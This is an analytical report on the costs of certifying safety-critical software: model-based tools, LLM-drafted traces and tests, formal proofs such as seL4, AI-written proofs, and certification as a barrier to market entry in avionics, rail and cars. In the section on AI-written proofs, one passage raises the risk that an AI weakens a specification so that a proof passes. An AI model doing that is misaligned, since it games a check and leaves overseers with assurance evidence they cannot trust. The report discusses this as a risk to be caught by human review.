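Airbus has long used SCADE, a modeling tool whose code generator is designed for qualification. *Cost effectiveness of formal methods in the development of avionics systems* (Pilarski, 1998) reports significant savings from SCADE and an earlier in-house tool at Aerospatiale, one of the companies that became Airbus. Wölfl and colleagues cite a 2003 report by SCADE's developer, Esterel Technologies, on Level A flight control software at Airbus. According to that report, tools generated 70 percent of the code, and each cycle of changes took a third to a quarter as long as with manual coding. The change-cycle figure doesn't measure savings across the whole project.

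Marketing for SCADE has also used a baseline of 16 person-years for 10,000 lines of Level B code, a figure that is hard to trace to any measured project. At 220 working days a year, it amounts to 2.8 lines a day. Rockwell Collins's Level B rates give 2.3 to 5.7 person-years for the same program. The Brazilian flight controls, at Level A, took about 9 person-years per 10,000 lines. If a tool halved the 16 person-years, the remaining 8 would still exceed the 5.7 for handwritten code at Rockwell Collins's slowest Level B rate. A buyer should therefore apply any percentage saving to the effort recorded on its own projects.

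MathWorks publishes similar success stories for Simulink. In *Airbus Helicopters Accelerates Development of DO-178B Certified Software with Model-Based Design*, an engineer reports that testing time for Level C software on the EC130 fell by two-thirds. He adds that the team shifted much of its testing effort to earlier validation work, so the overall saving must be smaller. *Bombardier Transportation Implements Model-Based Design to Accelerate Rail Propulsion System Development* reports a 45 percent cost reduction for one new function on a train.

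Broader studies find smaller gains. *A large-scale technology evaluation study* (2015) combines 13 industrial cases from cars, avionics and rail, in which companies used models for analysis and testing. Verification and validation cost 29 to 34 percent less on average, but products reached the market only about 8 percent sooner. Verification may not always have been on the critical path, which would explain the small gain in time.

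*Where is the Proof?*, by Mohagheghi and Dehlen, reviewed 25 papers on model-driven development in industry, most of them about software that needed no certification. In one comparison, commissioned by a company that sold software tools, a team using models finished an application in 330 hours, while a conventional team took 507.5. At another company, two developers built the same module both ways and were 27 percent less productive with models, or 10 percent less after discounting trouble with immature tools. Motorola reported that its productivity had risen two- to eightfold, but it had no common baseline. The reviewers considered the evidence too thin to generalize from and warned that companies are more likely to publish successes.

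Carmakers' experience is also mixed. *What is the Benefit of a Model-Based Design of Embedded Software Systems*, by Broy, Kirstan and colleagues, reports that some companies seem to benefit and others don't, and that tools and training require a large investment. Kirstan's dissertation tested 26 hypotheses about model-based development. According to *Dissertation summary costs and benefits of model based development* (2012), a post by LieberLieber, which sells modeling tools, the dissertation confirmed a time saving of at least 30 percent but found only a trend toward lower costs on single projects. It rejected the idea that models save money on code reviews.

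A company that already has disciplined practices can reasonably plan to save about 30 percent on verification, though its first project may well cost more than before.

### AI tools for requirements, traces and tests

People who use code generators still have to write the requirements and many of the tests. Large language models can draft both and propose trace links. In an example from *Using Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing Tasks in Requirements Engineering* (2024), one text describes a component that queues errors for a second component, and another text describes how the second component collects and reports errors. The language model linked the texts because the second supplied details that the first only mentioned.

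Researchers have since tested such tools on larger collections. *TraceLLM* (2026) examines whether carefully designed prompts work across fields including aerospace and healthcare. *Working Document -- Formalising Software Requirements with Large Language Models* (2025) covers turning written requirements into precise logical ones. In *Large Language Models for Requirements Engineering* (2026), people judged how well frontier models linked the goals of the Rust programming language project to related online discussions and explained each link.

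One measure in the Rust study was the share of top suggestions that were correct. That is useful to a developer looking for background, but developers on a certified project also need to know which links are missing. A tool that proposes 14,000 correct links but misses 1,000 others still leaves the evidence incomplete. The Rust project also does not have to satisfy a regulator. None of these studies measured hours saved on a certified product, so the effect on certification cost is still unknown.

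The savings from AI are also limited because a company must either check a tool's output or qualify the tool. Suppose an engineer needs five minutes to create a trace link and two minutes to check a proposed one. For 15,000 links, the work falls from 1,250 hours to 500, plus the time to search for missing links. To avoid the checking, the company would have to qualify the tool, which is difficult when the quality of the output depends on the wording of the prompt and the vendor regularly replaces the model.

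AI-written tests have the same weakness as the NH90's generated tests. If one model misreads a requirement and writes both the code and the test, the test will pass. A second model or a person working only from the requirement is more likely to catch the error, although two models with similar training may make the same mistake.

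## Replacing tests with machine-checked proofs

A test checks a program on one set of inputs, while a proof can cover every possible input. In a machine-checked proof, engineers state mathematically what the program should do, someone constructs an argument that the code always does it, and a computer checks every step of the argument.

Suppose the flight control computer stores its elevator limits in a table of 50 entries, numbered 0 to 49, with one entry for every 10 knots of airspeed. The program divides the airspeed by 10, drops the remainder and reads that entry. A test at 250 knots reads entry 25 and passes. This code contains no decisions, so that one test gives it full MC/DC. But at 500 knots the program tries to read entry 50, which doesn't exist, and uses whatever number is in that part of memory.

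An engineer who tries to prove that the index stays between 0 and 49 will discover this, because the proof fails unless the program guarantees that the airspeed is within a suitable range, such as 0 to 499. The programmer can then add a check that replaces lower readings with 0 and higher ones with 499, and the proof will succeed for every value the sensor could send.

This proof does not show that the 50 limits are correct. To show that a program does everything it should, engineers need a proof of functional correctness, which checks all of its behavior against a specification. microkerneldude's *Benchmarking Crimes Meet Formal Verification* (2025), a post on Gernot Heiser's blog, uses sorting to show how much depends on the specification. If the specification requires only that the output be in increasing order and as long as the input, a program can meet it by ignoring the input's values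 and returning 0, 1, 2 and so on. To rule this out, the specification must also require the output to contain the same numbers as the input, each the same number of times. A correct sorting program already meets this stricter specification, but the proof is longer.

Every proof depends on assumptions. *Mathematically Verified Software Kernels* (Potts, Bourquin and colleagues, 2014) groups them into three kinds: that the mathematical model matches the real system, that the stated properties are the ones people want, and that the proof tool is sound.

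### Which tests a proof may replace

DO-333, the formal methods supplement to DO-178C, lets companies use proofs as certification evidence. According to the seL4 project's *seL4 Proofs & Certification*, the supplement requires a notation with a mathematically defined meaning, a sound analysis method and a justification for every assumption.

| Activity | Can a proof replace it? |
|---|---|
| Tests of low-level requirements | Largely |
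| Structural coverage of those tests | Yes, but other objectives take its place |
| Tests on the target computer | Not entirely |
| Checking that the system requirements are right | No |

Coverage analysis does not apply where proofs have replaced tests. AdaCore's *Testing or Formal Verification* explains that DO-178C instead requires the team to show that it has fully proved each requirement, that the requirements are complete, and that the code contains no unintended data flows or unexplained parts. The team therefore avoids MC/DC but still has to look for the gaps that MC/DC is meant to reveal.

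A proof about source code also does not show that the compiler translated the code correctly. The team must either show that the object code keeps the proved property or test the object code.

A proof can save at most the cost of the work it replaces. Suppose unit tests account for $2 million of a $10 million project, and proofs costing $600,000 replace 80 percent of them. The company saves $1 million, or 10 percent of the project's cost.

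### What seL4 cost

The best public cost records come from seL4, the operating-system kernel that Heiser helped develop. Researchers at the Australian center NICTA completed its first correctness proof in 2009. The proof covers 7,500 of the kernel's 8,700 lines of C. It omits the remaining C, which starts the system, and 600 lines of assembly code. Klein, Andronick and colleagues explain in *seL4* (2010) that the proof rules out crashes, out-of-range array accesses and endless loops in the kernel, provided that the compiler, hardware and unproved code are correct.

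Trustworthy Systems' *Proof Statistics* reports that the whole project took about 25 person-years and estimates that repeating it would take fewer than 10. Of the 160 bugs found in the C code, testing and early use revealed 16 and the proof work revealed 144.

Published costs per line range from $127 to about $700. The two main accounts are Klein's *From a Verified Kernel Towards Verified Systems* and Klein and colleagues' *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel* (2014). The last column of the table is each cost per line multiplied by 8,700 and divided by the person-years.

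| Account | What it includes | Person-years | Cost per line | Implied cost of a person-year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Klein | The whole project, including models the team later dropped | 25 | About $700 | $244,000 |
| Klein | Work on the kernel proof itself | 12 | Under $350 | Under $254,000 |
| Klein and colleagues | Kernel, proof and reusable tools | 22.7 | $362 | $139,000 |
| Klein and colleagues | Estimate for another kernel | 8 | $127 | $138,000 |

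Most of the difference between $700 and $362 comes from the assumed cost of labor. The higher figure is based on only 10 percent more work, but on a cost per person-year that is about 75 percent higher.

The often-quoted cost of "less than $400" a line refers to the 2014 figure of $362. *Verified software can (and will) be cheaper than buggy stuff* (microkerneldude, 2016) describes this figure as excluding one-off investments in tools and proof libraries, but the 2014 breakdown includes about nine person-years of such work. Without that work, the cost would be about $218 a line at the same labor rate.

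Lines of code per day are easier to compare across projects because they don't depend on wages. At 220 working days a year, the 22.7 person-years come to 1.7 lines a day, or 2.9 if the work on reusable tools is excluded. The estimate for another kernel comes to 4.9 lines a day, almost the same as for the Brazilian flight controls. If the estimate is right, an experienced team could prove a small kernel correct with about as much effort as conventional Level A development. But the estimate leaves out the rest of the certification evidence, and it comes from the people who developed the method.

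Proofs also have to be maintained. The seL4 team reran its proofs automatically after every change, which showed exactly which parts no longer worked. As with the ten-line fix described earlier, the number of changed lines was a poor guide to the cost. One new system call took a day to design and write and less than a person-week to prove. Another change affected less than 5 percent of the code but broke properties that much of the proof relied on, and repairing the proof took about a person-year.

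### Where the $1,000 comparison comes from

The seL4 researchers often compare their costs with the $1,000-a-line rule of thumb mentioned earlier. That rule applies to evaluation under the Common Criteria, an international security standard with levels from EAL1 to EAL7. Trustworthy Systems multiplies $1,000 by seL4's 8,700 lines and concludes that a conventional process would cost about $8.7 million at EAL6.

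The figure comes from a single vendor, Green Hills Software (2004), which sells the INTEGRITY kernel. In a May 2004 press release arguing that Linux was unfit for US defense systems, the company's chief executive, Dan O'Dowd, said a thorough security evaluation would cost "over $1,000 per source code line." He based this on the company's experience with FAA safety certification, which he called only a subset of a full security evaluation, and argued that evaluating Linux would cost billions.

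That November, Hart (2004), a Green Hills employee, made a similar argument at a conference, writing in *SDR Security Threats in an Open Source World* that the costs of validating INTEGRITY "approach $1000 per line of code." This cannot have been the final cost of the kernel's security evaluation, which it did not pass until 2008.

Klein cited Hart's paper for the figure, and later publications called it an industry rule of thumb. A 2009 paper on seL4 gave it as $10,000, which Klein and colleagues later called "an embarrassing typo".

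O'Dowd originally used the $1,000 figure for evaluation, but Heiser's 2023 lecture slides apply it to everything from design to certification. The seL4 figures include design, code and proof but no outside evaluation. Klein concedes that the comparison "is not entirely fair", partly because the Common Criteria mostly address security rather than functional correctness. The comparison is therefore poor evidence that proof costs less than certification.

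### Why large specifications cost so much more

The cost of a proof depends more on the size of the specification than on the size of the code. Matichuk, Murray and colleagues (2015), in *Empirical study towards a leading indicator for cost of formal software verification*, analyzed 15,018 lemmas, the smaller theorems that make up a large proof, from seL4 and two other projects. The length of a proof grew roughly with the square of the length of the statement being proved. Their earlier work had found that effort grows in proportion to the length of the proof. Together, the two findings suggest:

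Proof effort ≈ c × S²

S is the size of the specification and c is a constant that depends on the method. Doubling the specification would quadruple the effort.

Large proofs rely on invariants, which are properties that must always be true, such as "every active task is in a queue". Each operation must preserve every invariant, so ten operations and ten invariants give 100 combinations to check, and doubling both gives 400.

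Dividing the system into k independent modules of equal size would reduce the effort:

k × c × (S/k)² = c × S²/k

Four modules would need a quarter of the original effort, but they also need specifications for how they interact. If these add 20 percent to the total specification, the effort comes to 36 percent of the original, plus the work of proving that the modules work together correctly.

The lemmas came from inside finished projects, so they don't show that whole systems follow the same rule. A 2025 post by microkerneldude gives the sizes of several verified systems in thousands of lines. If the rule held exactly and the methods were equally efficient, the last column of this table would be the same for every system.

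| System | Code | Specification | Proof | Proof per line of code | Proof ÷ specification² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| seL4 | 8.5 | 4.9 | 165 | 19 | 6.9 |
| SeKVM | 3.8 | 1.7 | 24 | 6.4 | 8.3 |
| CertiKOS | 6.5 | 1.4 | 95 | 15 | 48 |
| Ironclad (automated prover) | 7.0 | 3.5 | 33 | 4.8 | 2.7 |

The rule fits seL4 and SeKVM fairly well, but CertiKOS needed about seven times as much proof as seL4 relative to the size of its specification. A planner could use the rule to compare two designs that the same team would prove with the same tools, but not to set a budget.

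seL4 itself is hard to divide. Heiser (2026), in *seL4*, explains that the functions of such a minimal kernel are highly interdependent. In the first and larger stage of the proof, 80 percent of the effort went into invariants.

Other software is easier to separate. The same research group wrote a file system in Cogent, a language whose compiler produces C code along with a proof that the C is correct. Proving two of its operations took 0.6 person-years per thousand lines, compared with 1.4 for seL4. The two operations totaled only about 500 lines, so the rate might not hold for a complete file system. Partitioning also helps by keeping the software that needs a proof small.

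### SPARK, Tokeneer and Airbus

Industrial projects usually prove less than the seL4 team did. SPARK, a restricted version of the Ada programming language, lets tools check for errors such as out-of-range indexes and prove selected properties. According to Military Embedded Systems, Lockheed Martin first used it in 1997 for control software on the C-130J military transport. BAE Systems has since used SPARK to prove critical properties of that software during maintenance.

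The savings figures usually quoted for the C-130J come from Lockheed Martin and Praxis, the British company that then sold SPARK. They reported that Level A testing cost less than a fifth of the industry norm and that productivity was four times that of earlier comparable programs. Both companies had an interest in the project's success, and "the industry norm" is not a measured baseline. The savings can't be credited to proof alone either, because SPARK also excludes error-prone language features and checks how data moves through a program.

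The figures are clearer for Tokeneer, a demonstration system that controls entry to a secure room. The NSA hired Praxis to build it to find out whether rigorous methods could be affordable. Praxis recorded 260 person-days for 9,939 lines of code, or about 38 lines per person-day. That is several times the Level A rates given earlier and within the range for Level D. However, a small team of specialists did the work and measured its own hours, and the system never went through a full security evaluation. The proofs covered certain security properties and the absence of run-time errors, and outside researchers later found a few faults.

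In 2002, Airbus used a tool called Caveat to prove low-level requirements for A380 software instead of unit testing them. DO-333 documents this case. Correnson and Souyris (2017) note in *From 80% to 99%* that Caveat was qualified under DO-178B, but that engineers had to follow restrictive coding rules and assume that the program had no run-time errors.

Caveat was becoming obsolete by 2010, so Airbus worked with the developers of a newer tool, Frama-C, to automate more of the proof work. The title of their talk refers to raising the automated share from 80 to 99 percent. For a program that needs 10,000 small proofs, engineers would then have to complete 100 by hand instead of 2,000. Airbus can also avoid writing some specifications twice. According to *Formalise to automate*, a compiler can turn one formal description of a function into either a proof task or a set of unit tests.

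Airbus and another French manufacturer, Dassault-Aviation, found proof cost-effective, mainly because it saved time on work they had to repeat during maintenance. This is the companies' own assessment, and they do not appear to have published the data on hours that others would need to check it.

### Proofs written by AI

AI systems can now write very large machine-checked proofs. In October 2026 the company Axiom Math announced a computer-checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups in *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem*. The human proof of this theorem runs to about 15,000 pages. Dozens of AI agents, directed by the company's staff, completed the computer-checked version in 24 days, whereas the design and correctness proof of the seL4 microkernel took more than four years. The agents also found errors in the published arguments, most of them minor.

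AI-written proofs also need much less manual checking than AI-written tests and trace links, because a small conventional program can check every step of a proof, regardless of how the AI found it. The 2010 seL4 paper estimates that an independent checker for its proofs would need only a few hundred lines. A company could qualify the checker once and then change AI models without requalifying it.

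There is less evidence about AI-written proofs of real software. In a survey, Dantas and colleagues describe language models that work with an automatic program checker to repair faulty code, translate specifications and suggest loop invariants, which are facts that stay true each time a loop repeats. Dantas and colleagues also report industrial use at NVIDIA and Lockheed Martin. But Mugnier, Zhou and colleagues (2025) interviewed 14 experienced users of Dafny, a programming language with a built-in automatic prover, and found that companies still rarely used such tools because of the effort involved.

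There appears to be no public figure for the cost of an AI-written proof of certified software, but the seL4 records allow a rough estimate of the possible saving. Six of the eight person-years estimated for another kernel are for the proof. If AI did all of that work for free, two person-years would remain, and the cost would fall from $127 to about $32 a line. This is optimistic, because computing costs money and part of the proof work was deciding what the specification should be.

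### What would still cost money

Writing the two seL4 specifications took about seven person-months. The first stage of the proof led to about 300 changes in one and 200 in the other, and about half of these related to mistakes in the algorithms or design. Whenever a proof failed, the researchers had to decide whether to change the code or the specification. An AI making that choice could finish sooner by weakening the specification, as in the sorting example, so someone who understands the system would have to review every change to the specification.

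The requirements for a new aircraft function haven't had the decades of scrutiny that a famous theorem's statement has, and its designers may have got them wrong. A proof that MCAS met its requirements would probably not have prevented the 737 MAX crashes. In *DesCert*, Shankar, Bhatt and colleagues (2022) argue that an assurance case must cover the requirements, design, architecture and hardware platform as well as the code. If AI makes code proofs cheap, assuring these other parts will account for a larger share of the cost.

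Hardware can also limit how useful a proof is. Heiser notes that the seL4 proofs still apply only to a single core, while aircraft makers are having to move to multicore processors. The proofs also don't cover timing, which the researchers analyzed separately. They first calculated that the kernel could delay a response by about a second. A partial redesign reduced this to 481 microseconds, but proving one of the changes took nine person-months. The analysis later became outdated because Arm, the processor designer, stopped publishing how long each instruction takes. The researchers have since redone it for open-source processors.

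Regulators would also need to accept the evidence. The seL4 project considers its proofs stronger than the Common Criteria require even at EAL7, but an evaluation also covers testing, product support and vulnerability analysis. The project knows of nobody who has qualified Isabelle/HOL, the proof tool behind seL4, for a DO-178C certification. Isabelle adds no code to the aircraft, so it would need qualification only at level 4 or 5. The first company to rely on it would still have to produce the qualification evidence and explain an unfamiliar method to its regulator, but later applicants could probably reuse some of the work.

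## Certification cost and entry into avionics, rail and automotive supply

Certification is largely a fixed cost. Qualifying a proof tool, like producing most other certification evidence, costs about the same whether a company sells ten copies of its product or ten thousand. A supplier with large sales therefore pays less per unit than a small one that has to meet the same rules.

### A model of entry

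Suppose an incumbent and an entrant both make cockpit displays. Each spends $10 million on development and $10 million on certification, and each display costs $20,000 to build. The incumbent will sell 5,000 displays over the product's life, and the entrant will sell 500.

| Cost per display | Incumbent | Entrant |
|---|---|---|
| Development | $2,000 | $20,000 |
| Certification | $2,000 | $20,000 |
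| Production | $20,000 | $20,000 |
| Total | $24,000 | $60,000 |

If displays sell for $30,000, each sale contributes $10,000 toward the fixed costs, so a supplier needs 2,000 sales to break even, compared with 1,000 without certification. The entrant with 500 sales loses money either way, because development is also a fixed cost. In this example, certification turns a profit into a loss only for a company that could sell between 1,000 and 2,000 displays.

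The incumbent has already spent its $20 million, so it can respond to a rival by cutting its price. If it charges $24,000, it still earns $4,000 more than each display costs to build, but the entrant would then need to sell 5,000 displays to break even. A company that expects this price cut may decide not to enter the market.

Experience widens the gap because the incumbent already has qualified tools, accepted procedures and staff who know what the regulator wants. In the 1999 survey, respondents from companies with many approvals a year reported lower quality assurance costs. If experience saves the incumbent $4 million on its next certification, the entrant's extra cost is $8,000 for each of its 500 displays.

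### Britain's railway interlockings

The best public evidence comes from railway signaling, which competition authorities have investigated several times. An interlocking is the safety-critical system that lets a signal clear only after it has locked a safe route for the train. Siemens and Alstom now own the rights to a computerized version that British Rail developed in the mid-1980s. The *Signalling market study* (2021) by ORR, Britain's rail regulator, found that the two companies or their predecessors had made 97 percent of the interlockings installed since 1990. Their combined share of major signaling work for Network Rail, which runs Britain's main lines, rose from about 70 percent in 1999–2004 to a projected 90 percent in 2019–2024.

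Suppliers told ORR that adapting an interlocking for Britain costs about £15 to £20 million. They said developing one typically takes three to five years, and ORR saw evidence that it can take ten. At a profit margin of 10 percent, a company would need £200 million of work, about a quarter of Britain's annual spending on mainline signaling, to recover £20 million. Responses to ORR suggested that 10 percent was optimistic for a newcomer. At 5 percent, the company would need £400 million.

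The wait for the first sale increases the amount of work needed to recover the investment. If investors expect 10 percent a year, £20 million spent five years before that sale has to return about £32 million, which takes £320 million of work at the higher margin. With a ten-year wait, it takes about £520 million of work.

Suppliers may also receive less work than they expected. Network Rail bought most major signaling through framework contracts, which named the suppliers for several years but guaranteed them no volume. Between 2006–07 and 2020–21, it released only 45 percent of the signaling work it had planned.

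Certification accounts for only part of the £15 to £20 million. Network Rail told ORR that two interlockings from other European markets "easily met the safety requirements" but that their core software needed considerable redesign to follow British signaling rules. That redesign would cost money even if no regulator asked for evidence, although it also makes some of the old evidence obsolete. ORR does not separate the cost of redesign from the cost of certification.

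A newcomer also faces barriers that cheaper certification would not remove. It has to find a sponsor, usually one of Network Rail's regional asset managers, who will try the product on a real project. These managers are responsible for keeping trains running and gain little from being the first to use a new product. Their engineers must keep up a formal competency for every product they maintain, so a new type of interlocking requires more training and spare parts. ORR found that some regions' written policies named a preferred supplier's technology.

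The lack of competition may have cost Network Rail money. Consultants working for ORR found that 75 contracts awarded directly to framework suppliers ended an average of 31 percent over budget, while 22 contracts put out to tender ended an average of 4 percent under. When they left out one type of work, the direct awards averaged 33 percent over budget and the tendered contracts 9 percent over. The tendered projects may have been easier, and the comparison doesn't show how much of any extra cost certification caused.

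### What the merger inquiries found

In *Case M.8677* (2019), the European Commission blocked a merger between Alstom and Siemens's rail business. The public version redacts most figures for approval times and costs, but it compares types of equipment that differ in how much of the approval a supplier must repeat in each country.

The European Train Control System (ETCS) is a common standard for the onboard and trackside equipment that supervises a train's speed. Interlockings have no comparable European standard.

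| Equipment | Requirements outside the common European rules (suppliers' estimates) | Extent of the market, according to the Commission |
|---|---|---|
| ETCS on the train | 10 to 20% | Europe |
| ETCS beside the track | 20 to 40% | Europe |
| Interlockings | Nearly all | One country |

The Commission found that adapting a product to a new country cost a larger share of project value for interlockings than for ETCS. This supports the view that common standards make entry easier, because a supplier can reuse most of its evidence across a continent instead of only within a single country.

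But the suppliers that benefited were mostly well established. The European Commission found that the same few companies bid for on-board ETCS equipment across Europe, and it considered new entry unlikely. Keeping up with new versions of the standard takes further investment, and Bombardier and Ansaldo, both established suppliers, had trouble updating their on-board products. Trains also have to work with older national systems until ETCS replaces those systems. This requires an interface module for each older system, usually made by only one manufacturer, so a newcomer may have to buy it from a competitor.

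The experience of CRSC, a Chinese signaling company, suggests that certification alone doesn't secure entry into the European market. CRSC had obtained European certification for its on-board ETCS units, but by 2019 it had neither bid for nor won a mainline signaling contract in the European Economic Area. One customer doubted the quality of Chinese products, and Belgium's rail network raised national security concerns about buying from CRSC. The certificate also didn't cover national approvals or connections to older equipment, so CRSC still had regulatory requirements to meet.

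Customers can make approval less of an obstacle by letting a company get its product approved after it wins the contract. Belgium did this for a large contract in 2015. Ansaldo, Thales and Bombardier showed interest, but only Siemens and Alstom submitted offers that met the conditions. Siemens won, and so became the second company with an approved interlocking in Belgium.

Spain and Britain are useful to compare because both worked under the same European safety standards for rail software. The table shows the Commission's ranges for each company's share of separately ordered interlocking projects from 2008 to 2018.

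| Supplier | Spain | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|
| Siemens | 30–40% | 60–70% |
| Alstom | 10–20% | 10–20% |
| Thales | 20–30% | None identified |
| Bombardier | 10–20% | None identified |
| CAF | 10–20% | None identified |
| Atkins | None identified | 10–20%, almost entirely with Siemens or Alstom equipment |

Seven companies had approved interlockings in Spain, so the required integrity level can't by itself explain why Britain depended on two. Interfaces are a more likely reason, because Siemens's and Alstom's British interlockings both descend from British Rail's design and can communicate with each other's trackside equipment. No other company's interlocking could do this. The two countries also have different signaling rules and purchasing practices, so comparing them doesn't measure the effect of interfaces.

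When the European Commission (2020) allowed Alstom to buy Bombardier's rail business, it required Alstom to offer rivals older on-board units and interface information. The Commission evidently thought that access to interfaces would help competitors, even though a merger condition could hardly have changed the approval rules.

By 2023, four companies held 90 to 100 percent of the European market for digital mainline signaling, according to *Anticipated acquisition by Hitachi Rail, Ltd of Thales SA's Ground Transportation Systems* (2023), by Britain's Competition and Markets Authority. The authority was examining a merger between the second- and fourth-largest of the four. It concluded that the merger would substantially reduce competition in Britain unless Hitachi sold its mainline signaling business in Britain, France and Germany. The sale had to include staff, technology and a production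 and research site, so that the buyer would not have to develop and certify everything from scratch.

The CMA put a lot of weight on experience. Only the four leading companies had delivered digital signaling projects worth more than £100 million. Hitachi had more experience in Britain than Thales, but the CMA thought Hitachi's technology gave it only a small advantage in entry costs. Among companies of this size, the cost of approval seems to matter less than a record of finishing large projects.

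Network Rail has since tried to make entry more attractive. Its framework for 2024 to 2033 was designed to guarantee successful suppliers a minimum volume of work and to contribute to the cost of adapting products for Britain. If Network Rail paid half of a £20 million bill, a supplier with a 10 percent margin would need £100 million of work to recover its share, instead of £200 million to recover the full amount. Network Rail told the Competition and Markets Authority that some barriers would remain. In 2023 ORR described progress on its recommendations as good.

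### Avionics and the market for ready-made evidence

A handful of companies, including Honeywell, Collins Aerospace and Thales, supply most of the cockpit systems on large airliners. Certification is expensive even for them. Aviation Week reported that Rockwell Collins, now part of Collins Aerospace, spent more on certification than on product development. An entrant that did the same would need at least twice as many sales to break even as it would without certification. It could reduce that cost by selling at home first and delaying approval in other countries.

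Long product lives would make entry hard even if certification were free. Manufacturers seldom launch a new airliner, and they often choose a single supplier for a cockpit system that will stay in production for decades. A company that misses one program may wait ten years for the next. Airlines also need spare parts and software updates for as long as the aircraft flies, which favors suppliers that seem likely to stay in business. Certification strengthens established suppliers' advantage, because replacing an approved system means paying for recertification.

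Newcomers can succeed, as Garmin did. Two engineers with experience at an established avionics company founded it in 1989, and it sold navigation equipment to boaters, drivers and hikers as well as pilots. It could therefore spread some of its development costs over much larger markets, though not the cost of producing evidence for aviation certification. Its G1000 cockpit system began to appear in new light aircraft in 2004, and later systems went into business jets. Dynon, a smaller company, started with displays for home-built aircraft and only later moved into certified ones. These two examples don't tell us much about how many other companies were deterred by the cost of certification.

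Entrants can also buy part of their certification evidence. Rees (2015) reported in *RTI's New DO-178C Certification Package Will Reduce Cost of Certifying Unmanned Avionics* that Real-Time Innovations (RTI) had begun selling a Level A evidence package for its software, which connects an aircraft's systems. Another company, Verocel, had produced the package, which RTI's customers would use to get their aircraft approved.

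RTI says it can charge far less than a single project would pay to produce the same evidence, because several customers share the cost. It doesn't publish a price. To illustrate with invented figures, the evidence might cost $5 million to produce, and RTI might sell it for $400,000 per aircraft program.

| Buyer | Cost of producing its own evidence | Cost of buying it | Saving per program |
|---|---|---|---|
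| Entrant with 1 program | $5 million | $0.4 million | $4.6 million |
| Incumbent with 10 programs | $5 million | $4 million | $0.1 million |

Ready-made evidence saves the entrant far more per program than it saves the incumbent, because the incumbent could have reused its own. In this example, the ready-made evidence removes most of the incumbent's advantage for that component.

The entrant still has to certify its own application, and the evidence it buys may not fit its hardware. A more recent package, which RTI delivered to a customer in the US Army's helicopter modernization effort, covered the software on one four-core processor with an operating system from DDC-I. The makers of the circuit board and the operating system had their own evidence, so a customer that chose the same combination could buy much of the evidence it needed for the hardware and software beneath its application.

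Component vendors, like their customers, have to recover the cost of certification through sales. RTI reports that more than 200 avionics programs use its software, though some may not use the certified version. A new competitor would have to recover the cost of its certification evidence from far fewer buyers. Reusable evidence can therefore help new equipment makers while leaving them dependent on a few component vendors.

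### Cars

ISO 26262 is an industry standard rather than a law, and carmakers usually impose it on suppliers through contracts. A popular car sells far more units than any airliner, so the fixed cost per vehicle can be tiny. If the evidence for a brake controller costs $5 million, it adds $5 to each of a million cars, but a supplier that sells only 20,000 controllers has to recover $250 on each. A carmaker has little reason to pay the difference. A newcomer therefore needs a large order early, but carmakers tend to give those to suppliers they know.

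The standard also lets vendors sell precertified parts with written assumptions that the customer must check, as with reusable aviation software. QNX sells an operating system this way. RTI had its software certified to ASIL D running on QNX's system and an Arm processor. A small company that buys the QNX and RTI software can focus its own assurance work on the braking or steering function it wants to sell.

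Several companies want to use Linux in safety-related car systems. Carmakers can use its code without paying a license fee, and many programmers already know it. However, its thousands of contributors did not write the requirements and trace links that ISO 26262 expects, and a new version appears every two to three months. ELISA, a Linux Foundation project that began in 2019, develops methods for arguing that a Linux-based system is safe. Red Hat and Elektrobit have worked on commercial versions for uses up to ASIL B, a lower safety level than brakes and steering generally need.

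Although Linux is free, a vendor that pays to assess the safety of one version can charge for the results and for renewing them with each update. Carmakers might then depend less on the owner of an operating system but still depend on whoever maintains the safety evidence for Linux. Competition would improve if several vendors could afford to do that work.

Liability can be a larger obstacle than certification. If a faulty controller is in 500,000 cars and each repair costs $200, the recall costs $100 million, or 20 times the $5 million spent on evidence. A carmaker will want a supplier that can pay its share, and a startup may not be able to. An independent assessment gives the carmaker some reason to trust a company without a long record, but it doesn't help the company pay for a recall.

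### Separating certification from other barriers

The rail inquiries are the strongest evidence on entry, but they do not isolate the effect of certification. ORR examined why competition was weak, and the merger authorities examined whether a merger would weaken it further. All three inquiries describe approval costs alongside interfaces, uncertain orders and customers' preference for proven suppliers. For avionics and cars, the evidence here is mainly vendors' claims and the histories of a few companies.

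Certification probably keeps out some suppliers whose sales would cover development costs but not both development and certification. It explains less convincingly why a few very large companies dominate. Thales could afford approval in many countries but still had a much smaller presence in British signaling than Siemens or Alstom.

Measuring how certification cost affects entry would require a case where the rules differ but the product and its customers are much the same. Displays for light aircraft come closer to this than ETCS and interlockings do, because the electronics in a home-built airplane and a certified one can be nearly identical, while the rail projects differ in size and in how much they depend on older equipment. Researchers could compare the number of suppliers, their prices and their sales in the two aircraft markets, but would also need to find the companies that considered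 certification and decided against it.

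## Whether certification cost keeps safer equipment out of service

The similarity between displays for home-built and certified airplanes raises the question of whether the cost of approval kills people by keeping useful equipment out of aircraft. Hayhurst and colleagues warned in 1999 that excessive cost and delay could harm safety in this way. The harm is easy to overlook because crash investigators seldom have reason to mention a device that the owner couldn't afford, whereas they will probably find out if an approved device fails and causes a crash.

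### The argument in numbers

A stricter approval process removes some faults from new equipment. It also makes the equipment later and more expensive, so fewer aircraft carry it. Total risk rises if the second effect outweighs the first:

B × (N₁ − N₂) > F₁ × N₁ − F₂ × N₂

N is the number of aircraft-years flown with the equipment, written N₁ under the lighter process and N₂ under the stricter one. B is the number of deaths per aircraft-year that the equipment prevents, and F is the number that its faults cause.

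An angle-of-attack indicator shows pilots how close the wing is to stalling, or losing lift. Around 2012, the NTSB put deaths in US general aviation, which is mostly private flying and training, at more than 400 a year. *FAA Alters Angle of Attack for Crash Prevention* (Avionics Today, 2014) reports that the FAA attributed nearly 40 percent of fatal accidents to loss of control, mainly stalls. That suggests about 160 deaths a year in a fleet of roughly 200,000 aircraft. This example assumes that an indicator would prevent a tenth of those deaths in the aircraft that had one. The table compares two approval processes over ten years, using invented figures for timing and uptake.

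| | Lighter approval | Stricter approval |
|---|---|---|
| On sale from | Year 1 | Year 4 |
| Share of aircraft that have it once on sale | 30% | 10% |
| Aircraft-years with the device | 600,000 | 140,000 |
| Deaths prevented | 48 | 11 |

The stricter process leads to 37 deaths that the lighter one would prevent, so it saves lives overall only if the lighter one lets through faults that kill more than 37 people. If strictly approved devices cause no deaths, the two processes break even when faults in the lightly approved devices cause one death per 16,000 aircraft-years, or one per 1.6 million flight hours at 100 hours a year. The price matters more than the wait in this example, since the loss would fall from 37 lives to 14 if 30 percent of aircraft had the strictly approved device from year 4.

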